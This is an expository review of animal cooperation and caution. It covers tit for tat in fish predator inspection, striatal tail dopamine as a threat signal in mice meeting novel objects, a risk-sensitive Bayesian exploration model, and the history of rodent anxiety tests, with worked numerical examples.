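Dugatkin and Alfieri describe this choice with a benefit *B* and a cost *C*. If both fish inspect, they share the cost and each gets *B* − *C*/2. If only one goes, it gets *B* − *C* and the other gets *B*. If neither goes, both get nothing. For example, if *B* is 3 and *C* is 4, fish that go together get 1 each, while a fish that goes alone gets −1 and its partner gets 3. Each fish does better by staying back whatever the other does, but both would be better off going together than staying back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it arises whenever *C* is between *B* and 2*B*.

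One way to sustain cooperation in repeated dilemmas is tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. In 1987 Manfred Milinski tested whether sticklebacks do this by letting single fish approach a live predator beside a mirror. In a mirror parallel to the fish's path, the reflection seemed to swim alongside it, while in an angled mirror the reflection seemed to fall behind. The sticklebacks went closer to the predator when the reflection seemed to keep up, as tit for tat predicts. Dugatkin found similar results in guppies the next year, and Milinski, Külling and Kettler (1990), in *Tit for Tat*, argued that sticklebacks come to "trust" a partner that cooperates.

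Critics replied that fish like to stay together. A stickleback whose companion drops back may turn round to rejoin it, without keeping track of who has cooperated. The fish also may not face a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *B* were 5 instead of 3, a lone inspector would get 1, compared with 0 if neither fish went. Each fish would then have its own reason to inspect, and any help to the other would be a by-product. It is hard to tell which case applies, because safety and information are hard to measure on one scale.

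A later mirror experiment with guppies, by Dimitriadou and colleagues, gives the critics some support. It compared fish from places with many predators and places with few, and is summarised in Friesen (2021), *Social partner cooperativeness influences brain oxytocin transcription in Trinidadian guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*. A reflected companion made the guppies from places with few predators go closer to both a model predator and a harmless plastic plant, but made no difference to how close the other guppies went. If the companion mattered because it shared the risk, one would expect the reverse. Friesen also asks whether the mirror might have shown the fish a second predator, a possible problem for any experiment of this kind.

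Group size raises another difficulty. *Guppies in large groups cooperate more frequently in an experimental test* treats inspection as a volunteer's dilemma, in which one inspector is enough to inform everyone. If the expected harm from inspecting is a fifth of the benefit of the information, and every fish follows the same best strategy, each should inspect with a probability of 33% in a group of 5, 16% in a group of 10 and 8% in a group of 20, because a fish in a larger group can rely more on another fish to inspect.

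In the test, described in The Jerusalem Post's *Tiny fish buck sociological trend with large group cooperation*, researchers put a clay model of a pike cichlid into tanks with groups of guppies of these three sizes. They counted an inspection whenever a guppy came within 30 centimetres of the model. According to Lab Manager, fish in the largest groups averaged 14 inspections each in seven minutes, while those in the medium groups averaged 7, the lowest figure. Perhaps large groups are more likely to contain a few bold fish that others follow, or perhaps each inspector is safer in a crowd. The gazelles fit the prediction better, since among groups that approached a cheetah, the share of members taking part fell as the groups got larger.

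Guppies can also respond to an uncooperative partner by leaving. In one experiment, guppies whose companions had not cooperated during inspection preferred to join a new group, although they knew nothing about its members. Leaving in this way could bring cooperative fish together without any of them playing tit for tat.

*On closer inspection* (2023), a review of the dispute, calls for new tools to settle it. *Revisiting the cooperative predator inspection debate*, a conference talk from December 2025, describes an ongoing experiment that uses automatic tracking to record sticklebacks' every move. The subject meets either a model predator or a plant, and its partner either can or cannot see and approach the same object. Each of the four combinations has 25 pairs. If fish simply like company, a partner that comes along should make as much difference near the plant as near the predator.

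A larger effect near the predator would be consistent with tit for tat, but also with two fish that each inspect for their own benefit and feel safer together. The subject's next visit could distinguish between these explanations. After its partner has hung back, a fish playing tit for tat should refuse to lead, even if the partner is beside it again, whereas a fish that only wants company or safety should set off as before.

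## Dopamine in the tail of the striatum as a first estimate of threat

Mice approach a strange object much as guppies approach a predator, and eventually they either settle beside it or keep away. The mice that keep away seem to have learned that the object is dangerous, although it never hurt them. Ordinary learning from prediction errors can't explain this, because an animal that expects no harm and suffers none has no error to learn from. Researchers at Harvard have proposed that the brain gives a new object a threat value before anything has happened, and that dopamine in the tail of the striatum carries this first estimate.

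Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain. In the standard account, which dates from the 1990s, the activity of dopamine neurons matches a reward prediction error. The neurons fire in a burst when an animal gets a reward it did not expect, respond little to a reward it did expect, and fire less when an expected reward fails to come. This account fits the dopamine neurons that supply the ventral striatum, the lower front part of the striatum, a large structure that helps animals choose their actions. The tail of the striatum, at the rear, gets its dopamine from a separate group of neurons that behave differently.

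Menegas, Akiti and colleagues recorded the activity of dopamine axons in both regions (*Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, 2018). Siciliano, Mills and Tye describe the results in *Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling* (2018), and the table summarises them.

| Event | Ventral striatum | Tail of the striatum |
|---|---|---|
| Larger reward | larger response | small response, whatever the size |
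| Expected reward withheld | activity falls | little change |
| Bitter taste | activity falls | little change |
| Puff of air | activity falls | activity rises |
| Louder neutral tone | little change | larger response |

The tail of the striatum also responded more to new stimuli than to familiar ones. Siciliano and colleagues suggest that a puff of air or a loud noise resembles the rapid approach of a predator, while a bitter drink gives an animal a reason to change its plans but not to flee. If so, this region probably has little to do with how rats test food. The amygdala cells that link flavour with illness are better candidates.

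When Menegas and colleagues destroyed the dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum, mice avoided new or intense stimuli less, but their initial reactions did not change. Mice also avoided choices that triggered light stimulation of these axons, and stimulating the axons partly restored their avoidance of a familiar object. The researchers concluded that this dopamine teaches animals to avoid threats.

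### Twenty-six mice and a new toy

Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022), in *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, filmed mice as they investigated a new toy. Each mouse first spent 25 minutes a day for two days in an empty arena 60 cm square. The researchers then taped a toy, usually made of plastic bricks, to the floor near one corner and let the mouse explore for 25 minutes a day. Software tracked the mouse's nose, ears and the base of its tail. The researchers counted an approach as starting whenever the nose or tail came within 7 cm of the toy's centre.

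In the first ten minutes, all 26 mice approached the toy cautiously, with their noses towards it and their tails behind, which Akiti and colleagues treat as risk assessment. Some mice then began to engage with the toy, letting their tails come closer to it than their noses, while others never did so in a whole session.

These differences lasted. The time a mouse spent near the toy on the first day correlated with its time there on the second day (0.87) and the fourth (0.66). It did not correlate significantly with time spent in the same corner of the empty arena, so the mice differed in how they reacted to the toy and not just in how much they liked that corner.

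The 26 mice were the control groups of two comparisons. In one, nine mice met an unfamiliar toy, while another nine met a toy they knew from their home cages, which was new only in its location. Both groups began with tail-behind approaches, but the mice with the familiar toy soon engaged with it and spent more time near it. An unexpected object therefore seems enough to start risk assessment, while an unfamiliar one also delays engagement. The mice with the familiar toy had also had time to learn that it was harmless, so the comparison can't separate familiarity from learned safety.

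In the other comparison, the researchers used a toxin to destroy dopamine axons in the tail of the striatum in 17 mice and gave 17 others a harmless injection. The lesioned mice still began with tail-behind approaches, but they exposed their tails more often and spent more time near the toy. The drop in their tail-behind approaches was not quite significant (*p* = 0.069).

A second program divided the mice's movements into short, recurring patterns without using categories chosen by the researchers. Two of these patterns were a cautious approach and a cautious retreat. In mice without lesions, the retreat followed the approach 71% of the time, which suggests the mice were already prepared to withdraw when they set out. Lesioned mice made both movements less often, but the retreat followed the approach just as reliably.

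Akiti and colleagues also measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum in 15 mice. It rose around the time a mouse was closest to the toy and began to retreat. Mice with larger responses on the first day spent less time near the toy and took longer to expose their tails. Three mice never exposed their tails, and in the other 12, the responses were larger before the first exposure than after it.

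The recordings alone can't show that dopamine makes mice cautious, since a mouse that is wary for some other reason might also have larger responses. The lesions are better evidence that it does. The recordings do suggest that dopamine affects later behaviour more than it triggers an immediate retreat. Once the researchers controlled for how many approaches a mouse had made, its dopamine response was related to the type of its next approach but not its current one.

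### How a harmless toy can become frightening

Akiti and colleagues first tried a learning model in which the toy does a fixed amount of harm at every visit. The simulated mouse comes to expect the harm and stays away, so the model can't explain the real mice that eventually engaged with it. They then assumed that the toy does no harm but starts with a default threat value, which the mouse gradually unlearns. This starting value is pessimistic, whereas many exploring programs give unfamiliar options an optimistic one.

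A simplified version needs only two places, the toy itself and a spot nearby where the mouse decides whether to go on. At first the threat is 1.0 at the toy and 0 nearby. Nothing bad happens on a visit, so each visit reduces the threat at the toy by a fifth. The nearby spot leads to the toy, so its threat moves a fifth of the way towards the toy's:

new threat nearby = old threat nearby + 0.2 × (old threat at toy − old threat nearby).

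| Visits made | At toy, starting at 1.0 | Nearby | At toy, starting at 0.5 | Nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Suppose the mouse turns back whenever the threat nearby is above 0.35. If the toy's threat starts at 1.0, the mouse stops approaching after three visits. The visits in the lower rows of that column never happen, and the threat at the toy stays at 0.51 because the mouse no longer goes there and can't learn that the toy is harmless. If the toy's threat starts at 0.5, the threat nearby peaks at about 0.20, and the mouse keeps visiting until the threat is almost gone.

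In this model, neophobia develops during the visits. The first few visits make the mouse more afraid of approaching, even though each one lowers its estimate of the toy's danger. A small difference between mice can have a lasting effect. With these numbers, a mouse that starts at 0.84 comes to accept the toy, while one that starts at 0.87 ends up avoiding it.

The difference in the brackets is the threat prediction error, which Akiti and colleagues identify with dopamine in the tail of the striatum. If the toy starts at 1.0, the error is 1.0 on the first visit, 0.60 on the second and 0.32 on the third. The real dopamine responses also tended to shrink as the mice grew used to the toy.

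The full model includes uncertainty, which falls with each visit. The simulated mouse approaches cautiously while it is unsure whether the threat is above its limit, and engages only when it is at least 95% confident that the threat is below that limit. This explains why mice were briefly cautious with a known toy in a new place. They had unlearned the toy's default threat at home, but were still unsure what it would do in the arena.

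Akiti and colleagues suggest that the default threat depends on how physically striking an object is, for example how large or loud. This quick guess would be useful to an animal that might not survive learning the threat more accurately. But they did not vary these features in the toy experiment. They also did not fit the model's parameters to the mice's behaviour, and their simulations continued through every visit, so they inferred the permanent avoidance rather than simulating it. A later Bayesian model explains the same mice's behaviour by their beliefs about hazard and their aversion to risk.

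### Water beside a monster

The mice in the toy experiment lost nothing by staying away. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (2025), Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues gave thirsty mice a reason to face a threat. Each mouse left a shelter to fetch water in an arena with an unfamiliar object at the far end, a "monster" that never caused pain. When the mouse crossed an invisible line, the monster moved back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returned to the shelter.

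All 24 mice crossed the line the first time, but most then fled without drinking. Later that day, they increasingly turned back before the monster moved. This resembles the learning model, in which the threat spreads from the object to earlier points on the path to it. Over further sessions, the mice reached the water more often.

In 19 mice, dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose when the monster charged but not when the mice drank. Mice with larger dopamine responses avoided the monster more (a correlation of 0.69). A big monster produced a larger response than a small one, but each of these groups had only three mice. This result supports the idea that the default threat depends on physical features.

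Six mice with lesions of this dopamine input reached the water on their first trial with the monster. They still hurried back to the shelter, so they had evidently noticed it. In other mice, a drug that raised dopamine in the region increased avoidance of the small monster. These effects appeared too quickly to be explained by learning over many trials, so dopamine in this region seems to influence avoidance immediately as well as through learning.

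Most of the striatum's output neurons have one of two kinds of dopamine receptor, D1 or D2. Both kinds of neuron became active around the monster, but D1 neurons responded more strongly on trials when the mouse gave up, and D2 neurons on trials when it reached the water. Mice without D1 neurons in the tail of the striatum avoided the monster less. Mice without D2 neurons there behaved normally on the first day but, unlike the others, did not get better at reaching the water. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues conclude that D1 neurons promote avoidance and D2 neurons help the animal overcome it, while dopamine shifts the balance towards avoidance.

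These roles differ across the striatum. *Striatopallidal neurons control avoidance behavior in exploratory tasks* reports that inhibiting the output of D2 neurons in the dorsomedial striatum, a region nearer the middle of the brain, made mice less likely to avoid open areas.

In the toy model, a mouse engages because its estimate of the threat has fallen. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues think their mice overcame the threat without forgetting it, because the animals still rushed home after learning to get the water. That is plausible, but the lesioned mice also rushed home, so the rushing may have little to do with a threat estimate in the tail of the striatum, and the mice might just want to get away from a loud noise.

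Avoidance seems to depend on dopamine in the ventral striatum as well as in the tail. *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum supports global and local* (Green, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that also used the monster, reports that destroying the dopamine neurons that supply the ventral striatum impaired both avoidance and the pursuit of water. Dopamine in the ventral striatum tracked how fast the mouse was moving towards its current goal, which could be either the water or the shelter. Dopamine in the tail tracked how close the monster was and which way the mouse was facing. Avoidance may therefore need both a sense of where safety lies and a response to the threat in front of the animal.

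Hunger can change the balance too. *Hunger modulates exploration through dopamine signaling at the tail of striatum* (Kamath, 2025) reports that hungry animals explored a new object more, even though it was not obviously food. Neurons that become active during hunger reduced the brief dopamine responses in the tail of the striatum, and this reduction drove the extra exploration. If the result holds up, a hungry animal's short latency may reflect less caution as well as a greater desire to eat. The evidence so far is a conference abstract that gives no sample sizes.

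### Threat, salience or movement

The same dopamine could instead represent salience, meaning how much the animal expects an object to surprise it. Akiti and colleagues built a model on this assumption, in which low salience leads to engagement, moderate salience to risk assessment and high salience to avoidance, much as a single scale of fear would. This model also produced the variety of behaviour that they saw in the mice.

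In the threat model, risk assessment comes from uncertainty, so it could continue without dopamine in the tail of the striatum, whereas in the salience model dopamine promotes assessment. The lesioned mice still assessed the toy at first, which favours the threat model, but they made fewer cautious movements, which fits the salience model. The threat model can also explain the reduction, because a mouse that expects less threat should finish assessing sooner.

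Evidence from other experiments is also mixed. Zafiri, Salinas-Hernández and colleagues (2024) report that these dopamine neurons signal aversive prediction errors while animals learn to fear a cue. But *Nigrostriatal dopamine pathway regulates auditory discrimination behavior* describes trained mice in which dopamine in the auditory striatum responded more to tones that were harder to classify, with no sign of avoidance. Dopamine isn't limited to reward elsewhere in the striatum either. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that it also followed errors in predicting neutral cues in two other regions of the rat striatum.

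Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, propose that dopamine in the tail of the striatum reflects how unexpected the animal's own action is. If a mouse has turned left half the time after a sound, the prediction error when it turns left again is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it turns left nine times out of ten, the error falls to 0.1. The signal strengthens the link between the sound and the action, whether or not the action was rewarded, which helps form habits.

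The mice heard a burst of tones and moved to a port on the left or right, depending on whether the tones were mostly low or high. Dopamine rose when a mouse turned to the side opposite the recording site. The response shrank with practice and grew when an unfamiliar noise replaced the usual sound, but it did not change significantly when the reward was unexpectedly large or small. Stimulating dopamine release during a choice gradually made the mice repeat that choice.

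This theory could explain some of the results of the toy experiment. Turning away from a new toy is an unpractised action, so it should produce a large error at first, and the error should make the mouse more likely to turn away next time. The mouse could develop a habit of retreating without estimating any threat.

But the theory can't easily explain why dopamine in the tail of the striatum increases with the loudness of a tone. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues found this in mice whose heads were fixed, so they could not turn. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw responses to threats in the same mice that showed action prediction errors. However, their mice neither sought nor avoided places where they received dopamine stimulation, while Menegas and colleagues' mice avoided the stimulation in a choice task. The two teams may have activated different mixtures of cells.

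The best way to separate the three explanations would be to vary threat, surprise and movement independently, because in most experiments they occur together.

| Event | Threat prediction error | General salience | Action prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected puff of air, mouse still | response | response | no response |
| Harmless familiar tone at an unexpected time, mouse still | no response | response | no response |
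| Unpractised turn after a harmless familiar tone | response absent or small | response absent or small | response |

The puff and the tone would have to be equally surprising, and the researchers would need to measure small movements even in a mouse that seemed still. They should also record separately from two groups of dopamine cells. Greenstreet and colleagues point to evidence that cells expressing the gene *Slc17a6* respond to threats, that cells expressing *Anxa1* respond to acceleration, and that both supply the tail of the striatum. Threat and action errors could therefore both be real. Silencing one group at a time while mice explore a new toy would show which matters for neophobia. If Akiti and colleagues are right, mice should engage with the toy sooner when the threat cells are silenced, but not when the movement cells are.

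### Circuits that promote investigation

Dopamine in the tail of the striatum may explain why a mouse holds back, but not why it approaches. In the threat model, the drive to approach comes from another system. One candidate involves a pathway from the temporal cortex to the zona incerta, a thin region deep in the brain. Akiti and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ogasawara and colleagues, which described this pathway's role in novelty seeking in monkeys. The monkeys' dopamine neurons in the substantia nigra did not respond to novelty itself, so the search for new things may not depend on treating them as rewards.

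Other circuits may encourage investigation by reducing caution. *Inhibitory Pedunculopontine Neurons Gate Dopamine-Mediated Motor Actions of Unsigned Valence* describes a group of brainstem neurons that inhibit dopamine cells. When the researchers activated these inhibitory neurons, mice engaged more with a new object and retreated from it less. Activation also made the mice slower to start actions aimed at a reward, so it did not simply make them more eager.

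On Montgomery's two-drive view, a hesitant animal may be very afraid or just not very curious. Recording from the zona incerta and the tail of the striatum in the same animal could help show which.

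## A model of exploration with hazard beliefs and risk aversion

A mouse that avoids a new toy may expect danger, give great weight to bad outcomes, or have little curiosity. In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan (2025) built a mathematical model with a separate parameter for each of these possibilities. They fitted it to the behavior of the 26 mice that Akiti and colleagues had filmed with a new toy.

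The simulated mouse in Shen and Dayan's model plans a few steps ahead, unlike the one in Akiti and colleagues' model. It plans using its beliefs about what might happen near the toy, and revises them after each visit. Shen and Dayan wanted to explain more of the behaviour, including why mice approach at all, why they retreat, why cautious mice keep coming back and why bold ones eventually visit less.

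### Between the nest and the toy

The simulated mouse is at its nest, at the toy, or on its way back. The nest stands for everywhere away from the toy. Each time the mouse sets out, it chooses between a cautious approach, with its tail behind it, and a confident one, with its tail exposed. It stays at the toy for two, three or four turns and then has to return.

There is no predator, but the mouse imagines that one might detect it and that it might not escape. A confident approach satisfies more curiosity per turn, perhaps because the mouse can attend to the toy instead of watching for danger. But a confident mouse is less ready to run, so it is more likely to die if a predator detects it.

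### A hazard that grows during the visit

The mouse believes that a predator becomes more likely to detect it the longer it stays, because the predator has more time to notice it. The hazard on turn τ is

h(τ) = 1 − (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂) … (1 − θ_τ),

where each θ is the contribution of one turn. An equivalent formula is

h(τ) = h(τ − 1) + [1 − h(τ − 1)] × θ_τ,

so the hazard can only rise during a visit. Shen and Dayan set θ₁ to zero, since the mouse spends the first turn approaching. If the other contributions are all 0.2, the hazard is 0.20 on the second turn, 0.36 on the third and 0.49 on the fourth. It goes back to zero when the mouse returns to the nest, which is why the mouse makes repeated short visits instead of one long one.

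The mouse does not know the true contributions. Its belief about each one is a Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), with a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). The mouse behaves roughly as if it had already experienced *a* detections and *b* safe outcomes. Each time nothing happens, *b* increases by one.

Suppose two mice start with a mean of 0.2, one with Beta(1, 4) and the other with Beta(10, 40). After ten uneventful visits of two turns each, the first has Beta(1, 14), with a mean of about 0.07, and the second has Beta(10, 50), with a mean of about 0.17. The second mouse would need 100 such visits to become as optimistic as the first is after ten.

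Neither mouse has stayed for a third or fourth turn, so their beliefs about θ₃ and θ₄ are still at 0.2. The hazard on those turns falls anyway, because it includes θ₂.

| Estimated hazard | Both mice at first | Beta(1, 4) after ten visits | Beta(10, 40) after ten visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second turn | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Third turn | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Fourth turn | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

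Safe short visits therefore make longer ones look safer, and a mouse with flexible beliefs gradually stays longer.

### Curiosity as a pool

The mouse approaches because the toy might turn out to be rewarding. Shen and Dayan represent this motive as a pool of exploration reward, *G*, which starts at *G*₀. Each turn at the toy gives the mouse a fixed fraction ω of whatever is left, and a small amount *f* flows back every turn, wherever the mouse is. After a turn at the toy,

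new *G* = (1 − ω) × old *G* + *f*,

with *G*₀ as the maximum. If the pool starts at 10, ω is 0.2 and *f* is 0.1, the first turn is worth 2 units and leaves 8.1.

The fraction is larger in a confident approach, so the mouse gains more from each visit but uses up the pool faster. While the pool is nearly full, the mouse spends only one turn at the nest between visits. Later it has to wait for the pool to refill before another visit is worth the danger. Shen and Dayan call *f* the forgetting rate. The refilling makes sense if the mouse forgets what it has learned, or if it thinks the toy may have changed.

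### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

The last part of the model is the mouse's attitude to risk, expressed as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within the worst fraction α of outcomes. When α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean. Suppose a visit is worth +1 with probability 0.95 and −10 with probability 0.05. The mean is 0.95 − 0.50 = +0.45, so a mouse with an α of 1 should visit. But half of the worst tenth of outcomes are −10 and the other half are +1, which averages −4.5, so a mouse with an α of 0.1 should stay at the nest. Only a mouse with an α above 0.55 should go.

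Another way to calculate this is to divide the probability of the bad outcome by α, up to a maximum of 1. With an α of 0.1, a 5% chance counts as 50%, and the average of +1 and −10 is again −4.5.

Shen and Dayan use a nested version of CVaR, which applies α again at every step. Suppose a predator has a 10% chance of detecting a mouse and, if it does, a 30% chance of killing the mouse. With an α of 0.5, the mouse treats these chances as 20% and 60%, so it acts as if its chance of dying were 12% instead of 3%. A mouse with an α of 1 that wrongly believed the chance of detection was 20% would put its chance of dying at 6%. This is lower because a pessimistic belief about the hazard affects only the first step, whereas risk aversion affects both.

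Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024) compared nested CVaR with a version that commits to a level of risk at the first choice, using a task in which people pump up a balloon that may burst. For the same nominal α, the precommitted version produced more cautious choices within a single trial, so a value of α means little unless the version is also specified.

### Brave, intermediate and timid mice

Shen and Dayan reduced each mouse's behaviour to a few phases rather than fitting its exact paths. They recorded when the phases changed, how long the visits lasted and how much the frequency of visits changed. They then simulated mice with many different parameters and kept the parameters that produced behaviour most similar to that of the real mice.

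| | Brave (12 mice) | Intermediate (5 mice) | Timid (9 mice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | cautious, then confident, with less time at the toy later | cautious, then confident, with no later decline | always cautious, with less time at the toy later |
| Average prior for θ₂ | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Expected hazard of long visits | low | in between | high |
| Beliefs about hazard | flexible | mostly flexible | inflexible |
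| Fitted α | higher | in between | lower |

All three groups started with similar beliefs about the second turn, which explains why every mouse was cautious at first. They differed more in how dangerous they expected long visits to be and how quickly they revised their beliefs. Among the brave mice, those with a larger pool kept visiting frequently for longer, and those with a higher forgetting rate returned sooner in the later phase. The intermediate mice may have stayed interested because their pools were large or refilled quickly.

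Shen and Dayan also fitted the model to the nine mice that already knew the toy from their home cages. Eight behaved like brave mice and one like an intermediate mouse. The eight brave ones had lower and more certain estimates of the hazard, and smaller pools, than 11 brave mice that met an unfamiliar toy. Familiarity seems to have reduced both their fear and their curiosity. Because this comparison leaves out the timid mice, the difference in fear between the eight and a typical mouse with a new toy is probably larger.

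A mouse can engage quickly with a toy for different reasons. A mouse with a familiar toy may be fairly sure the toy is safe, while a brave mouse with a new toy is unsure but learns fast. In Akiti and colleagues' model, however, mice with a familiar toy are still unsure. These mice also had a higher fitted value of α, the risk-aversion parameter, which is surprising if risk aversion is a lasting trait.

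### How timid mice censor their own evidence

In this model, a timid mouse loses its curiosity before it has learned that the toy is safe. Suppose the two mice from earlier both start with a pool of 10 units, each short visit takes a fifth of the pool, and detection would mean an average loss of 5 units, allowing for the chance of escape. For simplicity, the mice are neutral about risk, and the pool refills too slowly to matter at first. A mouse makes another visit only if the reward is greater than the expected loss, which is its estimated hazard times 5.

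| Visits so far | Reward of next visit | Expected cost, Beta(1, 4) | Expected cost, Beta(10, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.86 |

The mouse with Beta(10, 40) stops after four visits, when its estimate of the hazard has fallen only from 0.20 to 0.19. The other mouse makes eight visits, and its estimate falls to 0.08. In the full model, this second mouse would probably have moved on to longer, confident visits by then and learned still more from them.

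Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. The timid mouse's reluctance keeps it from getting the evidence that would correct its mistaken belief. The mouse does not stop visiting altogether, however. In the example, the pool holds 4.1 units after four visits, and another visit becomes worthwhile once it holds a little over 4.6. If 0.1 units flow back each turn, the mouse returns after six turns at the nest. Real timid mice also kept visiting occasionally.

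In Akiti and colleagues' model, the first few visits make a timid mouse more afraid of approaching, and its avoidance can be permanent. In Shen and Dayan's model, the mouse becomes less afraid with every visit, but its curiosity fades faster than its fear. If its curiosity refills, the mouse should eventually become confident, since nothing bad ever happens to it. This could take a very long time, and the experiment covered only about 100 minutes with the toy.

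A longer experiment could show whether timid mice eventually engage with the toy. Shen and Dayan also expect forced exposure to make them engage sooner. A researcher could test this by confining timid mice near the toy for a while, then letting them choose freely. But confinement itself can frighten a mouse, so a control group would need the same confinement without the toy.

### Pessimism or risk aversion

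The fits do not show whether timid mice expect more danger or give more weight to the danger they expect. In the CVaR example, a mouse with an α of 0.1 that believes the chance of harm is 5% and a mouse with an α of 1 that believes it is 50% both value the visit at −4.5. If both stay at the nest, neither collects evidence that would make them behave differently.

For every group of mice, Shen and Dayan found that a lower α could compensate for a more optimistic belief about the hazard. They could fit the behaviour equally well with α fixed at 1 for all the mice, so explaining the data does not require risk aversion. But if every mouse had the same hazard beliefs, differences in α could not produce the full range of behaviour. For example, some mice went from visits of two turns to visits of three but never stayed for four. The model can reproduce this only if those mice expect the fourth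 turn to be especially dangerous, because lowering α makes a mouse more cautious about everything.

*Risking your Tail* (Shen and Dayan, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, also tested the fitting method by simulating mice with known parameters, fitting the model to their behaviour, and comparing the average estimates with the true values. The method recovered the size of the pool, the forgetting rate and the flexibility of the belief about θ₂ well. For α and the average belief about θ₂, it did worse than guessing the same average value for every mouse. The claim that timid mice are slow to change their minds is therefore better supported than the claim that they are averse to risk.

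This difficulty is not surprising, because Shen and Dayan fitted the model's nine parameters for each mouse to only four or five summary statistics. With so many parameters, a good fit is also weak evidence that mice reason in this way.

In the reviews eLife published with the paper, one reviewer similarly argued that such simple behaviour has many possible explanations, and that the model should count as a hypothesis for now. Shen and Dayan replied that removing any parameter except α made some mice hard to fit, and that they knew of no other model of risk-sensitive exploration to compare theirs with. They accepted that a mouse could behave the same way by following a ready-made habit, without calculating probabilities. After another reviewer questioned the claims about risk, they changed the abstract to describe brave mice as only "potentially more risk neutral".

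### What the model simplifies

In the model, visits can only get longer, but a few mice made shorter visits in the later phase. The model also does not easily account for mice that jumped from very short visits to very long ones when they became confident. Shen and Dayan suggest adding boredom, so that a mouse would leave when there was little left to discover.

Shen and Dayan used the exploration pool as a substitute for a fully Bayesian model, which would have been much harder to compute. In a Bayesian model, the mouse would have beliefs about what reward the toy might offer, and its curiosity would follow from the value of finding out. The pool describes how curiosity fades and returns, but it doesn't explain why one mouse starts out more curious than another.

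A simulated turn also has no fixed length in real time. Shen and Dayan counted two turns as a minute when they timed the phases, but they used a different conversion for visits to the toy, which made the longest visit less than four seconds.

The assumption that the hazard keeps growing during a visit may also be wrong. A long uneventful visit could convince a mouse that no predator is there, much as waiting seems to reassure killifish, so the hazard would rise at first and later fall. It is also doubtful that the hazard resets completely at the nest, since a predator that has noticed a mouse may remember where it went.

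### An experiment to separate the two

A pessimistic belief should lose its influence as evidence accumulates, while risk aversion should remain, so Shen and Dayan had expected their data to separate the two. They told the reviewers that it is hard to convince an animal that a single environment will never change, and that the test would need a series of environments. On their project page, they suggest using such a series to change the animals' expectations.

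One version could begin with a familiar water spout that delivers a harmless but unpleasant puff of air on a random 10% of visits. Suppose a pessimistic mouse starts with a Beta(10, 40) prior and an α of 1, and a risk-averse mouse starts with a Beta(5, 45) prior and an α of 0.5. At first, both act as if the chance of a puff were 20%. After 1,000 visits with 100 puffs, the pessimistic mouse estimates the chance at 10.5% and acts accordingly, while the risk-averse mouse estimates it at 10% but still acts as if it were 20%. The researchers would have to make sure every mouse completed the visits, for example by providing water nowhere else during training. Otherwise, the timid mice would again avoid the spout and gather too little evidence about it.

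The mice could then choose between this spout and a safe one that gives less water. A mouse that still avoids the risky spout may be averse to risk, or may just hate air puffs. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could train it with other puff probabilities. A mouse with an α of 0.5 should find a puff that comes half the time as bad as one that comes every time, because it already treats the 50% chance as certain. A mouse that only hates puffs should find the certain puff twice as bad.

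Finally, the researchers would test the same mice with a series of new toys. Half the mice would get only harmless toys, and the other half would get some that release a puff of air. If timidity comes mainly from pessimistic beliefs, this experience should change how the mice approach the next new toy. If it comes mainly from risk aversion, the mice that avoided the risky spout should be the slowest to engage in both groups. Both could be true, in which case the experiment would estimate each separately.

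## What the open field and elevated plus maze measure

The open field and the elevated plus maze are two of the most common laboratory tests of anxiety. Researchers usually read the results as a measure of anxiety, but curiosity, general activity and the wish to escape affect them too. Like many anxiety tests, both last only 5 to 15 minutes and reduce the animal's behaviour to a few numbers. Shen and Dayan could not separate pessimism from risk aversion even with about 100 minutes of film of each mouse.

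### In the arena and on the maze

The open field is an empty, walled arena. It was a circle 38 cm across in *The cerebellum regulates fear extinction through thalamo-prefrontal cortex interactions in male mice* and a square 44 cm wide in *Locus coeruleus α-synuclein overexpression induces prodromal Parkinsonian features in mice*. In both studies, the mouse started in the centre and had ten minutes to explore. Rodents tend to keep to the wall and make occasional trips across the middle. The experimenter counts the floor squares they cross and their entries into the centre, and measures how long they spend there.

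The psychologist Calvin Hall introduced the open field test in 1934 to compare how emotional individual rats were. He measured this by how much they defecated and urinated.

The elevated plus maze has four narrow arms in the shape of a cross, about half a metre above the floor. Two opposite arms have high walls and the other two have none. The experimenter puts the animal in the middle and records, usually for five minutes, how much of its time it spends on the open arms or how many of its arm entries are onto them.

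Dawson and Tricklebank (1995), in *Use of the elevated plus maze in the search for novel anxiolytic*, trace the maze to Montgomery, who noticed that rats spent less time exploring the open arms of a new Y-shaped maze than an enclosed arm. Pellow and colleagues (1985) validated the plus-shaped version for rats. Pellow and File (1986), in *Anxiolytic and anxiogenic drug effects on exploratory activity in an elevated plus-maze*, then used the ratio of open to closed arm entries to study new drugs.

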